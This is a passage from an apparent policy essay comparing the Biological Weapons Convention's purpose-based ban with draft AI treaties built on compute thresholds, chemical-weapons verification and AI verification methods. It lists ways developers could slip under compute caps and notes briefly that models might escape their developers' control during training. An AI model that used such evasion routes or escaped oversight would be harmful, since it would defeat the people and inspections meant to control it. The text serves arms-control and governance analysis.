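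Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute define superintelligence by capability. Their draft treaty describes it as AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because of the word "could", a system can meet this definition whatever its makers intend. The definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by capability, but they limit it by computing power because governments can measure that.

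Their limits work as follows:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train models without oversight or approval.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must report the training run in advance and give the treaty's technical body access to the code and data. Developers may use only approved techniques, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the technical body grants an exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.
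- For further training of existing models, the ceiling is 10²³ FLOP.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach the lowest limit and two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have exceeded the cap. Both drafts use the figure 10²⁴, but their caps differ somewhat because Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations as their standard unit.

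The 2025 draft brings purpose back in one sentence, under which AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Quantity can similarly count as evidence of purpose under Article I. But the inspectors in Iraq heard the government's explanation before they drew a conclusion, while the drafters made this inference in advance and allowed no rebuttal in the sentence.

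The rules on research also take some account of intended use. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify, and it encourages work on particular applications such as drug discovery. But the permission depends on results, so a team with purely medical aims would still fall under the restrictions if it discovered a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models.

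The head of the technical body may change these limits at once if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. At first the council has two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The two countries can also amend the treaty by agreeing with each other, while the other parties can only make recommendations. Changing the rules this way would be much faster than seeking consensus among 189 BWC parties, but most countries would have to accept rules that two others can rewrite.

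A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, uses the same definition of superintelligence and the same figures but spreads power more widely. A council of fifteen, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could change the limits by majority vote, and exemptions would need a two-thirds vote. A developer could train a mid-sized model if, within thirty days, the agency neither answered its request nor asked for more time.

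Proposed AI treaties still usually start from a limit on computing power. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes such a cap and asks when governments should raise it. Finke notes that a cap would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. Most supporters expect such limits to end one day, but none of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed, including the BWC, sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. Article I of the BWC hardly needs any, since its parties do not expect germ warfare to become acceptable. Finke recommends that a new organisation spend a fixed period working out the conditions for safe AI development.

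### What one comparison with the BWC concluded

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied the BWC and four other security arrangements to find lessons for AI. They mainly conclude from the BWC that an AI agreement needs strong verification. They attribute the treaty's failure to detect the Soviet programme to its reliance on governments' own reports. They also conclude that AI institutions must adapt quickly and employ skilled technical staff, citing the BWC's difficulties with synthetic biology as a warning.

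The warning about synthetic biology does not account for the purpose clause, so it is less apt than it seems. Article I already covers synthetic organisms. The parties have struggled to agree on what the clause requires and to check compliance, but the definition has not gone out of date. A compute threshold, by contrast, goes out of date as algorithms improve, so an AI treaty that relied on one would depend on its technical staff far more than the BWC does.

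The table compares the main texts with Article I. For texts without a settled verification system, the last column gives the evidence an investigator would most plausibly need.

| Instrument | What triggers the ban | How parties update it | What evidence shows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC, Article I | No peaceful justification for an agent's type and quantity | Shared readings at review conferences, by consensus | Stocks or equipment that no peaceful purpose explains |
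| Blinding-laser protocol | A design meant to blind, even as one function among several | Formal amendment | Specifications, test records and use in combat |
| Autonomous-weapons proposals | Loss of meaningful human control | Undecided | Records of each engagement, as ICRAC proposes |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A listed use or system behaviour | Undecided | Audits, capability tests and records of use |
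| Miotti's draft | Human-level AI or above, or more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Yearly conference, and a planned agency | Undeclared hardware or a training run above the cap |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Ability to destroy humanity, or unauthorised training above the limits | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Training records, chip monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers |

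## Would a purpose-based ban work for AI?

A purpose-based ban could cover deliberate efforts to build weapons with AI, including by methods nobody has invented yet. It would not cover a dangerous system built for good reasons. Inspectors would also struggle to apply it without a simpler rule about where to look.

### The case for a purpose test

The main alternative, a numerical limit on computing power, goes out of date as developers learn to train models more efficiently. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre), the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that pace, a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would no longer prevent it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al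 Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) supports a global cap but accepts that any fixed number would soon be obsolete.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A threshold meant for a few frontier models soon covers many ordinary ones.

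Specific rules also leave room for evasion. Before the First World War, states had banned only poison gas released by projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre note was technically allowed. Compute thresholds have similar gaps. Ansari lists four: a developer can fine-tune an existing powerful model, transfer a large model's abilities to a new one, enlarge a model after training it below the limit, or use the extra computation to run the model rather than to train it. A ban on building weapons with AI would apply in all four cases because the developer's aim is the same.

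A purpose test also needs no amendment when the technology changes. The protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers based on what they were designed to do, regardless of their power, and Lamberth and Scharre judge it successful so far. But this is limited evidence for AI, because they also find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of little military value, and many armed forces expect AI to be very valuable.

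### Nearly every model has a peaceful use

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI with electricity. The same language model can draft letters, write software and help someone attack a computer network, so its owner can always give a peaceful reason for having it. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists this mix of civil and military uses as one reason AI would be harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

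Quantity, the other half of Article I's test, doesn't help much with AI. If a state holds a thousand times more toxin than its hospitals need, the excess needs an explanation. But a single copy of a model could serve either a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and further copies cost almost nothing.

Supporters of a purpose test can reply that it should apply to what people do with a model. Perry Robinson describes the Chemical Weapons Convention as a ban on particular purposes, not on chemicals. It allows industry to make chlorine by the tonne but forbids anyone to fill a shell with it. An AI treaty could likewise permit a general language model but forbid governments to fine-tune it to design pathogens as weapons. This is a good answer for deliberate weapons projects and specialised tools, but part of the objection still holds, because the general model stays lawful however capable it becomes.

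### Dangerous systems built for good reasons

Al Ramiah and colleagues worry that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI, even if its developer had entirely peaceful aims. They therefore want to stop the largest training runs before uncontrollable capabilities appear, whatever the system is for. Advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, have a similar worry on a smaller scale. They warn in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people may misuse AI tools in chemistry through ignorance, inexperience or too much trust in automated results.

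A purpose-based ban on AI would be hard to apply even if, like Article I, it depended on justification rather than intent. No medical need justifies a tonne of toxin, and arguably no medical benefit justifies a system that its builders cannot control. But a hospital's needs are easy to estimate, while experts disagree about whether a given system is controllable, and the people building it will usually believe that it is. To settle the question, governments would have to agree on a test of dangerous capabilities, which would in effect make the ban a regulation of capability.

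This objection therefore holds against a treaty that relies on purpose alone. It is also why the draft treaties on superintelligence ban systems whatever their makers intend.

### Intent is hard to see in software

A weapon that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors could ask to examine the software, but Lamberth and Scharre observe that a state could install a different version after the inspection, far faster than it could build a missile. Continuous monitoring might catch the change, but it might also cause false alarms. For example, if a state made a harmless update on the eve of a conflict, its rivals might mistake it for a violation.

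Lamberth and Scharre also suggest regulating features that can be observed. For example, states that feared swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, much as some Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads. Such a rule is easier to check because it doesn't depend on purpose.

Mistakes about purpose can do serious harm. James Lewis of CEPA recalls that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons.

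Still, people who train a model leave records of what they are trying to do, including their data, code, budget requests and messages. Ansari describes proposals to make cloud companies ask large customers who they are and what they want the computing power for. A customer could lie, but inspectors could compare the answer with the other records, as they compared Iraq's purchases of growth medium with its hospitals' needs. If inspectors have access, the purpose of software is probably no harder to establish than the purpose of biological work.

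### Can anyone define an "AI weapon"?

In an online discussion about what biological arms control could teach AI governance, the original poster thought a complete ban on AI weapons unlikely because such weapons are very hard to define precisely. A commenter countered that systems that identify and destroy targets on their own seemed a clear example, and doubted that separating them from civilian software would be much harder than separating biological weapons from civilian biology. The commenter thought states could ban research on such weapons, or projects devoted to artificial general intelligence, without restricting image recognition.

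Clear examples of AI weapons exist, but a purpose-based treaty may not need to define the term. Article I of the BWC works without defining a biological weapon, because it covers any agent or toxin that lacks a peaceful justification. "AI" itself is a more troublesome term because, as Lamberth and Scharre note, people disagree about which technologies count. Negotiators could avoid the term by banning any use of computers to develop a biological weapon. That ban would be clear, but it would add little to the BWC, which already bans developing biological weapons by any method.

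### Should governments amend existing treaties instead?

Lewis concludes that governments should use a purpose-based ban for AI. In his view AI "is not a weapon", though it can improve weapons, and governments may never need an agreement specifically about it. He also thinks nobody yet understands AI well enough to write durable thresholds. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement, can base thresholds on a missile's range and payload, but AI has no agreed equivalent.

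His doubts about thresholds partly support a purpose test, which doesn't need thresholds. He also says that in talks on conventional arms, China always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. A rule about purpose would leave less room for that. It also matters less how long a threshold stays useful if crossing it leads only to an inspection and the parties can easily change the number.

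Lewis's preference for amendment makes most sense for biological weapons, because Article I already covers agents designed with AI. It makes less sense for the risk of a civilian laboratory losing control of an AI system, which weapons treaties do not address. Amendment may also be slow, since in 2022 the BWC's parties could not even agree on how to interpret the existing text.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines a purpose test with lists

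The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention used one tool to keep the ban from becoming outdated and another to create a system that inspectors could operate.

1. A purpose test sets the scope of the ban. In the text published by the OPCW, chemical weapons include all toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit those purposes.
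2. Three lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that need checking. Schedule 1 contains those with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large amounts. Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so a poison on no list is still illegal as a weapon.
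3. Governments declare the sites that work with listed chemicals, usually above a set quantity. For Schedule 3, it is 30 tonnes a year.
4. Inspectors visit the sites to confirm that the declarations are accurate and that the work is consistent with the treaty, as guidance from the UK government (2016) explains. They had made 4,891 visits to industry in more than 80 countries by August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).
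5. A state that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection". The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No state has ever asked for one.

So the lists can fall behind chemistry without weakening the ban, but inspectors will mostly be looking for older weapons. When the OPCW was new, Perry Robinson noted that its staff watched only 29 chemicals and 14 chemical families. For everything else, the treaty left the purpose test to each country's own authorities. He thought Britain's authority did this better than others, yet its annual report for 1998 did not expressly mention the test.

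Inspectors also visit plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because owners could convert some of these plants to weapons production. They get much less scrutiny. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a government to declare a site only if it makes more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals a year, or if a single plant there makes more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716* provide for 120 hours' notice and a 24-hour inspection at these plants, compared with 48 hours' notice and a 96-hour inspection at Schedule 2 sites.

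Plants of this kind made up about 85 per cent of the nearly 5,000 sites open to inspection when inspectors visited their thousandth, according to the OPCW. Member states budgeted for only 210 industry inspections in 2026 (OPCW, 2025). If the number of sites has not changed much, each would be inspected once every 24 years on average. The rules for unlisted chemicals would not require a small laboratory to declare that it was making a few kilograms of a new poison.

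AI may widen this gap. The OPCW's advisers say that AI tools could help people design toxic chemicals with less time and expertise, and that the schedules may not cover some future threats. Automated laboratories could also remove some of the usual signs of weapons work.

Governments can also lie in their declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of declared chemical agents for destruction, but the OPCW never managed to confirm that its declaration was complete. OPCW staff later documented many chemical attacks in Syria and identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible for some of them. The inspectors exposed the deception, though they did not prevent it, and no one could have exposed it under the BWC.

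### What an AI version could check

An AI treaty that followed this pattern would ban certain hostile purposes and separately set conditions under which developers must declare their work and allow inspections. Triggering these requirements would not itself breach the treaty.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements through control of chips, defines a compute threshold as the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors must verify everything above it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly. The panel could adjust it whenever a new model matched an older one's test scores with less computation. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without the full parliament's approval.

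A trigger based on capability would be harder to operate. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an AI model helped non-experts plan simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some participants had only public tools such as a search engine, and others had the model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave expert-quality instructions, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks.

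Gupta and colleagues set their criteria before they saw the results, and treaty parties could do the same. But the study measured only written plans, and a test like this needs many participants and a model that already exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones, so they would use compute as the main trigger.

Ansari rates twenty hardware-based methods of verification and finds that inspectors could already use visits to data centres, monitoring of electricity use and cloud companies' records. Electricity use can reveal a large computer cluster, but not whether the cluster is training a model or simulating the climate. Software can identify AI training from a cluster's activity with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

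These methods mainly show how much computing is being done, but a purpose test needs evidence of what the computing is for. Developers could save copies of a model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data, so that inspectors could repeat parts of the training and check whether the results match. Ansari classes this method as still needing research, along with chips that securely count their own operations. Such chips might take up to four years to develop and another four to come into wide use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence but would not by itself establish compliance.

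Older methods may be better for finding out what people intend. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence work. Some are not ready for use, but several would give inspectors access to the people and documents behind a project.

### An illustration: three training runs

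In a hypothetical case, three laboratories each use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model on biological data, which would take a thousand Nvidia H100 chips about a week. The first wants to design vaccines. The second wants to design weapons but says it is working on vaccines. The third wants a general tool for drug discovery, but its finished model can also help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

| Training run | Purpose test alone | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP alone | Purpose test, with inspections above 10²³ FLOP |
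|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, after an inspection |
| Weapons | Illegal, but nobody has a reason to look | Lawful | Illegal, and inspectors have a chance to find out |
| Peaceful aims, dangerous capabilities | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful, unless the treaty adds a rule on capabilities |

The compute threshold applies equally to all three runs. Lowering it to 10²³ FLOP would stop both the weapons project and the vaccine project. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put all three runs in its middle band, where inspectors must approve them in advance, but it does not make purpose the test for approval.

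Under the combined system, inspectors visit all three laboratories. The first two have the same chips, similar electricity bills and much of the same data. The first laboratory's budget, staff experience and planned experiments fit a vaccine project. Developers at the second have been scoring the model on how harmful its designs are and have no plans to test a vaccine. Some of the evidence would be ambiguous, since vaccine researchers also study how viruses escape immunity.

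The second laboratory could avoid the visit by fine-tuning somebody else's finished model with less than 10²³ FLOP. The ban would still apply, but the laboratory would be as hard to find as a small workshop making an unlisted poison.

Under a purpose-based ban, inspectors could find dangerous capabilities in a laboratory's model and still have no breach to report if the laboratory was using it for medical research. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial precedent for closing this gap, because it restricts Schedule 1 chemicals more tightly than others. States may make them only in limited quantities and for a few purposes, such as medicine and protection, so even a peaceful purpose does not justify a large stock. An AI treaty could similarly let the laboratory use its model for medical research under agreed security but forbid it to publish the weights. Inspectors would still need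 a finished model to test, so they would be too late to address the risk that a model might escape its developers' control during training.
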